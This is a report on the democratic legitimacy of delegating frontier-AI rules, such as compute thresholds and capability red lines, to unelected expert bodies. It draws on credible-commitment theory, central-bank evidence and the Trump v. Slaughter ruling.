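# Unelected expert bodies and the democratic case for delegating AI rules

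## What unelected expert bodies are and which AI decisions they might take

Democracies hand some public decisions to experts whom voters do not choose and cannot dismiss. Central bankers set interest rates, nuclear regulators decide whether a reactor may run, and the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what states do with their nuclear material. Governments now also write rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of these rules depend on measurements that few legislators could make or check, so expert bodies are obvious candidates to set those rules.

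Voters can remove legislators who set a bad rule, but they cannot vote out an unelected expert who sets the same rule. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, starts from this problem in his essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* for The Regulatory Review. He argues that elections let citizens separate their feelings about the government of the day from their feelings about the system of government, so that after a failure they can dismiss the government and keep the system. Citizens lack that option with officials they cannot vote out. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, calls this a "basic democratic puzzle" and asks what makes these bodies' decisions legitimate if no chain of accountability connects them to citizens.

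### What counts as an unelected expert body

Political scientists call unelected bodies with public authority "non-majoritarian institutions", because their power does not rest on a majority of votes. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) describes them as institutions that fulfil public functions but do not answer directly to voters or their representatives. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines them as bodies that hold some specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and are neither elected by the people nor directly managed by elected officials. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (Bovens and Schillemans, 2020) instead classifies bodies by whether an elected politician heads them and whether elected representatives directly control them.

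Most bodies meet either all three definitions or none of them. Majone's sounds the harshest, but he adds that agencies free from direct political control can still be publicly accountable, since American agencies must give reasons, hold hearings and defend their decisions in court. The management test is probably the easiest to apply. An ordinary ministry department fails it, while an agency with some formal ties to a ministry can pass.

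Courts also fit the scholarly definitions, but they are a poor model for AI rules. *Non-Majoritarian Instruments and Institutions* (Armeni and Eckes, 2026) points out that courts act after the fact, and only when somebody brings a case, whereas regulators act in advance. A rule about which AI models need safety tests has to exist before anyone trains those models. Official advisers fall outside the scholarly definitions because they hold no authority, yet they can shape a rule as much as anyone. In this report, "unelected expert body" therefore includes advisers as well as bodies with legal powers, provided that their members are unelected and hold their posts for their expertise, and that politicians do not run the body from day to day.

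Such bodies are common and mostly recent. Bovens and Schillemans cite an inventory by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop of almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries, in seven sectors, including energy, medicines and food safety. Governments created 85 per cent of them in the 1990s or 2000s.

### Four kinds of power

Frank Vibert's typology, the best known, sorts these bodies by task: service providers, risk assessors, regulators, auditors and appeals bodies. It puts the European Central Bank in the same class as the Dutch weather service, so for a question about democracy it is more useful to sort them by what they can make other people do.

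Advisory bodies cannot compel anyone to act. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, for example, evaluates the dangers of foods and chemicals, but other authorities decide what to do about them. Bovens and Schillemans report an OECD survey in which every participating country had permanent independent advisory bodies, from six in Peru to fifty each in Lithuania and Sweden. Ministers may ignore their advice, though doing so can be embarrassing if it has been published.

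A standard-setter writes specifications that gain legal force only when someone with authority adopts them. In the Basel Committee, for example, central banks and bank supervisors agree how much capital banks should hold, but governments can decline to follow. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) counts European responses to the Basel standards as a case of non-compliance.

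Regulators with binding powers issue rules, grant or refuse licences and impose fines. A firm that disagrees must comply or go to court. The extent of a regulator's power depends on which of its decisions ministers can overturn. When Majone wrote, the German Federal Cartel Office had wider powers than any other competition authority in Europe, but the economics minister could still overrule it. The minister did so when the office objected to the merger of Daimler-Benz with the aerospace firm MBB, a case Majone calls exceptional.

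International secretariats, the permanent staffs of organisations that states create by treaty, are further removed from voters. Citizens elect a parliament, the parliament sustains a government, and that government is one of many in the body that instructs the staff. In 1993 the German Constitutional Court found this chain good enough for the European Union because the member states were democratic, had signed the treaties and could leave. Majone accepts the court's argument for the parts of the Union in which governments bargain with one another. He rejects it for the parts that protect citizens' rights even against a member state, since a state can hardly lend its own legitimacy to a body that exists to overrule it. By this reasoning, the court's argument would cover an AI secretariat that only compiled reports for governments, but not one that could declare a country's leading model too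 dangerous to release.

### Delegation, mandate and insulation

Delegation is the legal act by which a legislature, a government or a group of states grants decision power to another body. The mandate is the goal and the limits that they write down for it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons for delegating:

- to make promises more credible;
- to obtain technical knowledge that politicians lack;
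- to save legislators the work of constantly refining rules;
- to avoid blame for unpopular policies.

These reasons explain why politicians delegate, but they may not give voters a reason to support it. Blame avoidance is the clearest example, because it makes it harder for citizens to tell whom to punish. Politicians also copy other countries. Contributors to the project that Thatcher and Stone Sweet led describe competition authorities spreading through Europe in an "orgy of borrowing", but the existence of an AI regulator in a neighbouring country would not show that either country needs one.

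Expertise alone does not justify letting an unelected body make decisions, although it looks like a better reason and is the first to come up when the subject is AI. A legislature that lacks only knowledge can get it from advisers. Majone observes that legislators write tax law in great detail and hire experts when they need them, and Tucker points out that an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. For both writers, bodies whose decisions politicians cannot easily change need a further justification, which is credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the government can no longer easily break it.

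Insulation is legal protection from political interference. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, divides it into three attributes: control over the policy instruments that the legislature has delegated, job security for the people who decide, and a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote. Tucker calls a body with all three an independent agency. By this definition, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, was only semi-independent, because Congress set its budget every year. The Environmental Protection Agency was an executive agency, over which the president had day-to-day leverage.

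After President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies. The Ford School's *SCOTUS removing all fetters of executive power* discusses the ruling. A new federal AI regulator in the United States could therefore hardly count on job security to insulate its leaders from the president.

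Thatcher and Stone Sweet offer a more general measure, which they call the zone of discretion:

*zone of discretion = powers delegated − controls that the delegating authority keeps*

Some controls are fixed in advance, such as a narrow mandate, and others are available afterwards, such as a power to annul decisions. Neither term has a unit, so the subtraction is a way of thinking, not a calculation. It explains why a body with sweeping powers may have little freedom if a minister can reverse whatever it does. Constitutional courts and independent central banks have the widest zones of discretion. National regulators have narrower ones, since ordinary legislation can usually reverse their decisions or abolish the regulators themselves.

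An agency can be more or less independent in practice than its legal form suggests. Britain's National Rivers Authority was formally separate from the environment ministry, but its first head resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him to go easy on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. The German Cartel Office, by contrast, became much more independent than its founding law suggests. Bovens and Schillemans cite a survey in seven countries in which almost all heads of autonomous agencies named central government as their most important stakeholder.

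A legislature can usually take back the power it has delegated to an expert body, but this legal right is weak reassurance if nobody can muster the votes to use it. Thatcher and colleagues studied what happens when politicians openly attack the legitimacy of these bodies, and found that most survived with little loss of autonomy and some gained autonomy. Instead of taking powers back, politicians tended to use other tactics, as when the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization. The bodies may have survived because legislators, on reflection, still wanted the arrangement, or because repeal was too hard. Tucker notes that in the United States laws are difficult to pass and, once passed, difficult to remove.

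### Agents and trustees

In this literature, the "principal" is the authority that delegates power and the "agent" is the body that receives it, not an AI agent. An ordinary agent does what the principal currently wants, while a trustee serves a goal that the principal set earlier, even if the principal would now prefer something else. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, treats this fiduciary relation as central to how such institutions should work.

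Suppose a parliament creates an AI regulator whose mandate forbids companies to release any model that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two years later, a new government worries that a domestic company is falling behind and asks the regulator to approve a model that might break this rule. A regulator acting as an agent would comply, while one acting as a trustee would refuse and point to the mandate. The government would then have to change the law in public or drop its request. The trustee would be obstructing the elected government of the day, but to uphold a decision made by elected representatives.

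Under the definition in Alter (2008), *Agents or Trustees?*, a principal chooses a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, lets it decide by its own best judgement or professional criteria, and has it act on behalf of a beneficiary. In the example, the beneficiary is the public that a biological weapon would endanger. Writing about international courts, Alter argues that threats to cut a trustee's budget or replace its members work less well than they would on an agent, because a trustee that gives in loses the reputation that made it worth appointing. The legal scholar Paul Stephan, however, argues that international judges who know that states can replace them have every incentive not to upset those states. Alter replies that the theory behind this view can't be refuted in practice, because if a court never clashes with governments, one can always say that it was afraid to.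 It would be just as hard to tell whether an AI regulator that never clashed with the government was afraid to.

Real bodies mix the two roles. The European Commission resembles a trustee when it enforces the competition rules in the treaties, and an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has worked out exactly where on the scale an agent becomes a trustee. Their rule for design is that politicians can keep extensive controls and lose little if they delegate to get technical help, but every control they keep weakens the promise if they delegate to show commitment. Someone who wants an AI regulator to be a trustee therefore has to show that there is a commitment problem, not just that AI is complicated.

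### Two AI decisions

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of computer arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as a single addition or multiplication. Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of these steps, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into it. It is a total, like the distance a car has driven, and not a speed. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens would need

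6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A compute threshold is a quantity of this kind written into a rule, so that a legal duty or a ban applies only to models trained with more computing than the threshold. The duties can resemble those that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union has a compute threshold in its AI Act, and the United States is debating one. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the former Trump administration adviser David Sacks objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He said it was about a hundred times below the computing used for the leading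 models and could burden smaller developers to the advantage of richer ones.

A capability red line is a rule based on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing went into it. It names an intolerable ability or behaviour and requires developers to stop development or release, or to apply strict safeguards. One example is a ban on releasing a model that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. To apply that ban, somebody has to decide which test to run on the model, how much help is "substantial", and how sure the testers must be.

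A legislature could settle either matter itself by writing the number or the test into the statute. Or it could state a purpose, such as preventing mass casualties, and leave the rest to an expert body that can revise the rule as the technology changes. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of frontier models will subject relatively harmless models to needless regulation, and that too narrow a definition will presumably miss some of the dangerous ones.

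Both decisions look technical. This matters because, as Fjørtoft shows, the usual defence of expert bodies depends on politicians choosing the goals and experts finding the means without bringing in values of their own. Sacks's complaint is already about who should bear a burden, which is not obviously a question for engineers. Majone, who favours delegation, warns that in any such transfer elected politicians cannot hand over their legitimacy along with their powers. The first question is therefore whether an insulated body can be democratic at all. If it can, the second is whether a democracy may insulate decisions such as the choice of a compute threshold or a capability red line.

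## The argument from credible commitment

The most developed case for taking decisions away from elected politicians comes from monetary economics, and it holds even if they are well informed and sincere. It starts from time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. People who understand this will not believe the announcement, even if the government means it.

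*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams. Once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, so a government that cares about its citizens will build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. The government chose well at every step, but by the time it chose, it could no longer influence the decision to settle. Kydland and Prescott therefore want policymakers to follow rules even if they are not "stupid or evil".

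### The inflation model

Firms and workers agree wages in advance, on the basis of the prices they expect. If inflation then turns out higher than they expected, labour is cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Whoever controls the money supply can always try to produce such a surprise. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write society's loss in each period as

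*loss = ½aπ² − b(π − π<sup>e</sup>)*,

where π is inflation in per cent, π<sup>e</sup> is the inflation that people expected, *a* measures how much inflation hurts and *b* how much society gains from each point of surprise. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 4.

A policymaker with discretion takes expectations as given. When inflation is π per cent, raising it slightly adds π per point to the loss and brings a benefit of 4 per point, so the policymaker stops at 4 per cent. But the public can work this out, so it expects 4 per cent. The surprise is then zero, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. If the policymaker could promise zero inflation and the public believed the promise, inflation and the loss would both be zero.

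| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Commitment that people believe | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promise that people believe and the policymaker breaks | 0% | 4% | −8 |

The country with discretion gets 4 per cent inflation and no extra jobs. A promise alone cannot help, because once people believe it, breaking it brings a gain of 8 (last row).

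Concern for its reputation might restrain the policymaker. Barro and Gordon assume that a public that has caught the policymaker cheating expects the discretionary rate for one period and then trusts again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 now and a loss of 8 next period, and since people generally care somewhat less about later losses than about present ones, the policymaker cheats. Reputation can make a less ambitious promise credible. If *q* is the weight the policymaker gives to next period's losses, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is 4(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). This is about 0.2 per cent for a patient policymaker with *q* = 0.9, and 1.3 per cent for one with *q* = 0.5.

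The argument so far does not require an expert body. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that the public could easily check, such as constant growth in the money supply. But a rule simple enough to legislate cannot respond to events that nobody foresaw, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) instead proposes a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. With the numbers above, a banker whose own *a* is 2 would choose 2 per cent inflation, and society's loss would fall from 8 to 2. The same banker would do too little for employment after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives extra but not unlimited weight to inflation.

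This result is awkward for a democrat, because voters get more of what they want from an official whose goals differ from theirs. Defenders of delegation have to argue that the official serves voters' long-run goal, even against what voters would ask for in a given month. That argument is easy to make in the inflation model, because the voters' goals never change and delegation leaves them better off by those goals.

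### From central banks to regulators

Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, extended the argument to regulation in general. Spitz (2023), in *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy*, retells his main example. A government passes a strict pollution law with the support of most voters. A year later, the economy is in a depression, an election is near, and people worry more about unemployment than dirty rivers. The government asks parliament to soften the law, or quietly slows enforcement and cuts the inspectors' budget. Polluters conclude that they can ignore the rules, and part of the money already spent on cleanup is wasted.

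This case is weaker than the inflation model because the voters have changed their minds and the government is following them, which many people would consider democratic. Majone answers that democratic governments hold power only for a time and that no majority can bind the next. Politicians therefore have little reason to pursue policies whose benefits come after the next election, and others have little reason to rely on such policies. Majone fairly describes a drawback of elections, but that doesn't establish that the voters of the first year should overrule those of the second.

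Majone's account of public utilities comes closer to the original model. A company that has built a water network cannot take the pipes elsewhere, so politicians can please every customer by forcing prices below cost. Companies foresee this and build too little, and customers suffer. He cites economic historians who argue that nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 because the cities, which had regulated the companies until then, could not convincingly promise to treat investors fairly.

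Governments also make promises to one another. If several countries agree to fine industrial polluters, each national regulator will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and the other countries will find it hard to tell. Majone argues that a supranational body makes such an agreement more believable, because a government cannot coerce other governments into trusting it.

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested whether governments behave as Majone's theory predicts. He scored the legal independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries, with a ministry counting as zero, and found that regulators of newly opened markets, where governments have to attract investors, tended to be the most independent. In Britain, the telecoms regulator scored 0.74 and the food agency 0.41. There are exceptions, such as the British medicines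 agency, which scored 0.70. Still, the pattern suggests that governments have mostly made regulators independent to reassure companies about politicians. An AI safety regulator would have to reassure the public about companies, so the record of utility regulators offers less support for it.

### What the record of central banks shows

The evidence that independence works comes mostly from central banks. In the early 1990s several teams, including Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers in 1993, compared countries and found that average inflation was lower where central banks were more independent. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, the correlation was clear and the finding influenced the reforms of the time. Research also supported the prediction that the lower inflation would not reduce employment on average, according to the Royal Swedish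 Academy of Sciences.

A correlation of this kind could instead reflect public attitudes, since a public that hates inflation may both give its central bank independence and punish any government that lets prices rise. The attitude would then explain the low inflation as well as the law. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, also describes the spread of the reforms as an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution". If most countries reform within a few years of each other, anything else that lowered inflation in those years will look like an effect of the reform. The Bank of England, for example, became independent only in 1997, but Paul Tucker says in Macro Musings' *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power* that tight policy in the early 1990s, when Britain tied the pound to the German mark, helped to break inflation.

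Later studies try to deal with this. The European Central Bank followed reforms in 155 countries over fifty years and controlled for many other influences. It found that central bank independence helps keep prices stable by making policy more credible, particularly in democracies, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). Comparing countries before and after reform is better than comparing them at a single point in time, but governments still choose when to reform, and a central bank has a stake in finding that independence works.

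Other research measures the effects of political interference. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, collected records of personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Maryland Today's *UMD study presidential pressure on Fed boosts inflation down the road* puts the total at more than 800, of which Richard Nixon had 160 in five years and Bill Clinton six in eight. Since a meeting need not involve pressure, Drechsel used the well-documented case of Nixon pressing the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to separate pressure from ordinary contact. He found that pressure raised prices strongly and persistently and had no positive effect on economic activity. In an earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), he calculated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level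 by more than 8 per cent.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, but economic growth also rose after they arrived. The model allows for both this growth and Drechsel's result, though they seem to conflict. Surprise inflation creates jobs until people come to expect it, and Drechsel found that political pressure moved expectations more than an ordinary loosening of policy did. Politicians keep interfering because of this brief growth.

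Together, the studies make it likely that insulation lowers inflation, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much. Statisticians measure inflation every month, but they could not measure an AI regulator's success in the same way, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented.

### The argument rebuilt for AI

The same problem could arise with a capability red line. In an invented example, a government bans the release of any model that crosses the line. A developer can take a safety measure early in training, such as leaving dangerous biology texts out of the training data. The measure costs 10 and cuts the expected harm from 50 to 5. Releasing the finished model is worth 60 to society.

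If the developer skips the measure and the government enforces the ban, society gets nothing. If the government waives the ban, society gets 60 − 50 = 10. A government that looks only at the finished model will grant the waiver, and the developer, who foresees this, skips the measure and saves the 10. If the developer had believed the government would enforce the ban, it would have taken the measure, and society would have got 60 − 10 − 5 = 45. The government's freedom to make the better choice at the end therefore leaves society 35 worse off.

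In general form, the argument for an insulated AI regulator has five premises:

1. Society is better off if developers take certain safety measures before a model is finished.
2. Developers decide about these measures partly by predicting whether the government will enforce its rules.
3. Once a model is finished, elected politicians will be tempted to waive the rules.
4. An insulated expert body would resist that temptation better.
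5. No milder remedy would work as well.

If all five hold, delegation gives the public more of what it already wants, as in the inflation model, and the charge that delegation thwarts democracy is much weaker.

The premise about early safety measures applies only to those that become impossible or much more expensive later, because only they create time inconsistency. If the developer in the example could add the measure to the finished model for the same 10, the government would not need to commit to anything. It could refuse release until the developer had added the measure, and it would want to, because 45 is more than 10. Filtering the training data is probably one of the measures the premise covers, since undoing a mistake there may mean training the model again. Monitoring how customers use a model is not, because a developer can start that at any time.

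The assumption that people predict what policymakers will do is easier to accept for AI than for wages. In the inflation model, millions of workers and firms must guess what the central bank will do, while a handful of frontier developers can pay staff to follow the government closely. But developers also have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and their reputations, so the prospect of a waiver will change only some of their decisions.

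In the example, nobody has to behave badly for the waiver to happen, but this depends on the numbers. If the expected harm were 200 instead of 50, a government that counted the harm fully would enforce the ban without outside help. Pure time inconsistency therefore applies to models that are dangerous but still worth releasing, and not to the catastrophes people usually have in mind when they talk about red lines. In the catastrophic case, a waiver happens only if somebody ignores part of the harm. Ministers might ignore it because it would fall on other countries or come after the next election, or because a rival state is about to release a similar model. Firms might ignore it because they collect much of the 60 and bear little of the harm, and voters might if they enjoy the product now and don't think about the risk.

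It matters which of these groups is responsible, because insulation protects a regulator from politicians and the voters behind them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the November 2026 US midterm elections, while pro-safety groups did well. This is a little evidence against the view that the public is demanding lax rules. If the pressure comes from firms, elections may be a useful check on it, and a regulator that voters cannot reach might be easier for the industry to win over.

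The elections are a weak test, however. Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. More importantly, time inconsistency predicts that people will favour strict rules in advance and regret them later. Voters who support a ban in November may still want a waiver once a finished model could help to treat their illnesses or keep their employer in business. A better test would be how voters react when a regulator blocks a popular model.

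An insulated regulator might not hold out, because the same politicians who might waive a ban can also change the regulator. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, makes this objection about central banks, arguing that a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the temptation to the government's decision whether to enforce the contract. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reply that sacking a central banker is costly, and that this cost lets some economies keep inflation at zero when they otherwise could not. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* finds that such costs solve the problem fully only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the arrangement.

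These positions are closer than they sound. In the example, the waiver is worth 10 to the government. If overruling the regulator would hurt the government by 15, through bad headlines and lost votes, the ban holds. But if the model is worth 100 instead of 60, the waiver is worth 50 and the government grants it. Insulation thus makes a waiver harder to grant but not impossible, and it fails when the stakes are highest. Overruling a regulator has also become easier in the United States, now that the Supreme Court lets presidents dismiss the heads of agencies. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* warns that even without dismissing a central bank's governor, a government can rewrite the bank's legal mandate or make resistance harder.

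Even a regulator that nobody threatens needs a reason to stick to the rule. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, complains that the literature after Kydland and Prescott assumes one. He argues that officials will keep to the mandate if they value the esteem they get from the public and their peers for doing so more than their popularity or their next job. For AI the next job is a serious worry, because developers would most like to hire the people best able to judge their frontier models. Esteem also depends on others being able to see whether the regulator has succeeded. As Tucker puts it, committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all". A mandate to keep AI safe would be too vague, but a mandate to block any model shown by a named test to help with biological weapons might be specific enough.

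Kydland and Prescott mention a milder remedy in passing, a law against building on the flood plain. If no houses are built there, the government never has to decide whether to build dams to protect them. Likewise, a legislature could require developers to filter their training data and could send inspectors during training. Compute thresholds suit this approach because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, so its duties can begin then. The case for insulating a body from political pressure is therefore stronger if the body judges finished models against a red line than if it sets a compute threshold. The case for insulating the body that sets the threshold becomes somewhat stronger if developers have already spent billions on data centres and ask the government to raise the threshold.

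An ordinary statute can also be a commitment if it is hard to repeal. Gilardi notes that a country in which many parties can block new legislation has more stable policies and so less need to delegate, but if it does delegate, people have more reason to believe that the arrangement will last.

The mildest remedy would be to let developers bind themselves, but their record in 2026 is mixed. In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics held this against it in the statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

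Barro and Gordon's model fits both events. Reputation can sustain modest promises, but it sustains less when the promiser is more impatient. OpenAI probably gave up less by its decision, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that kept a promise to pause alone for as long as safety requires could lose its place in the market. The word "unilateral" also points to a different problem. A company that would gladly pause if its rivals did too needs a rule that binds everyone, not help keeping its word to itself. An ordinary law could supply that rule without an insulated regulator.

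### Locking in a mistake

Commitment does harm when the rule is wrong. Suppose the expected harm in the example is only 5 even without the safety measure, because the experts who drew the red line overestimated the danger. Enforcing the ban then gives up a net benefit of 60 − 5 = 55. Inflation targets carry less of this risk, since economists have studied the effects of moderate inflation for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, and a body chosen for its firmness may be slow to admit that it is enforcing the wrong rule.

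The standard reply is that a legislature can revise the mandate. Tucker says of central banks that the elected assembly frames their mandate and may rescind or recast it, so the experts never have final authority. But developers have little reason to believe a mandate will last if parliament can easily change it, and making it hard to change also makes the mistake hard to correct.

To ease this dilemma, Kydland and Prescott suggest letting Congress change its economic rules at any time, but having each change take effect only after two years. For AI, a legislature could provide that any relaxation of a red line applies only to models whose training begins afterwards. A developer with a finished model would gain nothing by lobbying for a change, so developers would still have an incentive to take precautions early, and the legislature could correct its errors for later models. The drawback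 is that a harmless model barred by a mistaken rule would stay off the market unless its developer trained it again.

Kydland and Prescott also allow for quicker changes in emergencies, which could undermine the commitment. If ministers can declare an emergency, they are likely to do so whenever a foreign rival releases a better model. If only the legislature can declare one, the commitment is safer, but the country will react more slowly to a real emergency.

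## The objection that experts must answer to elected leaders

The commitment argument shows what voters might gain from a regulator that politicians cannot easily overrule. It does not show that the regulator has a right to give orders, since a capable dictator might also keep inflation low. The main democratic objection to insulated experts is about this right:

1. Public power is legitimate only if the people who hold it answer to someone whom voters can remove.
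2. Insulated experts do not answer to anyone whom voters can remove.
3. Therefore, the power of insulated experts is illegitimate.

The objection depends on what "answer to" means. If it means that an elected leader can dismiss an official at any time and for any reason, insulated experts do not answer to elected leaders, but neither do independent judges, and few people think courts are illegitimate. If it means only that elected politicians appoint the official, write the mandate and can change it, most expert bodies pass. The objection therefore needs a definition that rules out regulators without also ruling out judges.

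### The chain of accountability in Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In ruling against her, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its unanimous 1935 decision upholding the same protection.

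Chief Justice John Roberts argues that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. The president needs officers because nobody can carry out all the laws alone, but in his view these officers use the president's power rather than their own, and a president who cannot dismiss them cannot be responsible for what they do. Roberts borrows a phrase from James Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. Under this argument, a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss breaks the chain. Roberts writes that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame, "and whom to fire".

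The rule does not cover judges, because the Constitution gives them a separate power. It applies only to those who carry out the laws, and Roberts has no doubt that the FTC does so when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. In 1935 the Court called such work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", labels that Roberts rejects.

He also doubts that insulation produces neutral experts. Quoting an earlier opinion, he says independent agencies are insulated from the president but not from politics, and the result is often "increased subservience to congressional direction". He cites a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a professor and now one of the dissenting justices, made much the same point.

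This claim helps Roberts's constitutional case but weakens the general objection, because an agency that defers to Congress does answer to people whom voters can remove. Roberts complains that it answers to the wrong elected branch. A democrat could still object that Congress's influence is hard to see. Everyone knows who is responsible for a president's order, but a committee chair's private call to an agency may serve the voters of a single district, and the rest of the country may never hear of it.

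### The dissent and a warning from the majority

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, begins with matters that Congress and presidents have kept at a distance from partisan politics: nuclear energy, the money supply, workplace safety, consumer products and chemical hazards. She agrees that officials should be responsive to the president, but treats this as one constitutional value among several, alongside stability and impartial administration. She fears that an agency without protection will favour a president's allies and go after his enemies.

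Sotomayor also argues that protected commissioners are still accountable. The president chooses the FTC's chair, can influence its budget and could always dismiss a commissioner for neglect or misconduct. The agency's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although its members were protected under all four.

The terms of office support her argument. With five seats and seven-year terms, an FTC seat falls vacant about every 1.4 years, so a new president can fill a majority of three in a little over four years even if nobody leaves early. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and 14-year terms, so a seat falls vacant every two years and filling a majority of four takes eight years. Protected experts therefore answer to voters, but with a delay. That delay also makes their promises credible, so the disagreement is about how long the delay should be.

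She also objects to who made the decision. Congress began creating commissions of this kind in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents accepted them, but six justices, whom voters also cannot remove, have now taken the option away from elected politicians. Roberts replies that the other branches cannot amend the Constitution by agreeing to ignore it. He notes that in 1983 the Court struck down a device Congress had adopted nearly 300 times for overriding executive decisions.

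That reply depends on his reading of the Constitution, whose text mentions dismissal only by impeachment. Both sides therefore turn to the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could remove the head of the foreign affairs department. Roberts takes the outcome to mean that Congress cannot limit the president's power of removal. Sotomayor answers that the members were arguing about whether the Senate had to consent to a removal, and never settled whether Congress could require a good reason for one. She adds that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees with her on this, including some who favour the majority's general view.

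Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but is uneasy about what follows from it. He doubts that neutral experts ever ran these agencies, partly because policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when technical experts do it. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to the timber industry. But Congress gave such agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the attempt. Gorsuch writes that electoral accountability is good but "cannot be the only thing".

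Gorsuch's warning applies directly to AI. If Congress told an agency to stop "unacceptably dangerous" models and said no more, the president could in effect decide whose models were dangerous. A company that had fallen out with the White House would have reason to worry. Gorsuch wants the Court to make Congress write the important rules itself. If a majority of the justices agreed with him, Congress might have to put a compute threshold into the statute, even if experts wanted a more flexible rule.

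### The same objection in a parliamentary system

Roberts's conclusion depends on American institutions. Americans elect a president separately from the legislature, and the Constitution gives the president the executive power. In a parliamentary system, voters elect a parliament, and ministers answer to that parliament, staying in office only while it supports them. If a parliament creates an AI regulator by statute, sets the grounds for dismissing its head and can repeal the statute, the regulator answers to elected representatives even if no minister can give it orders.

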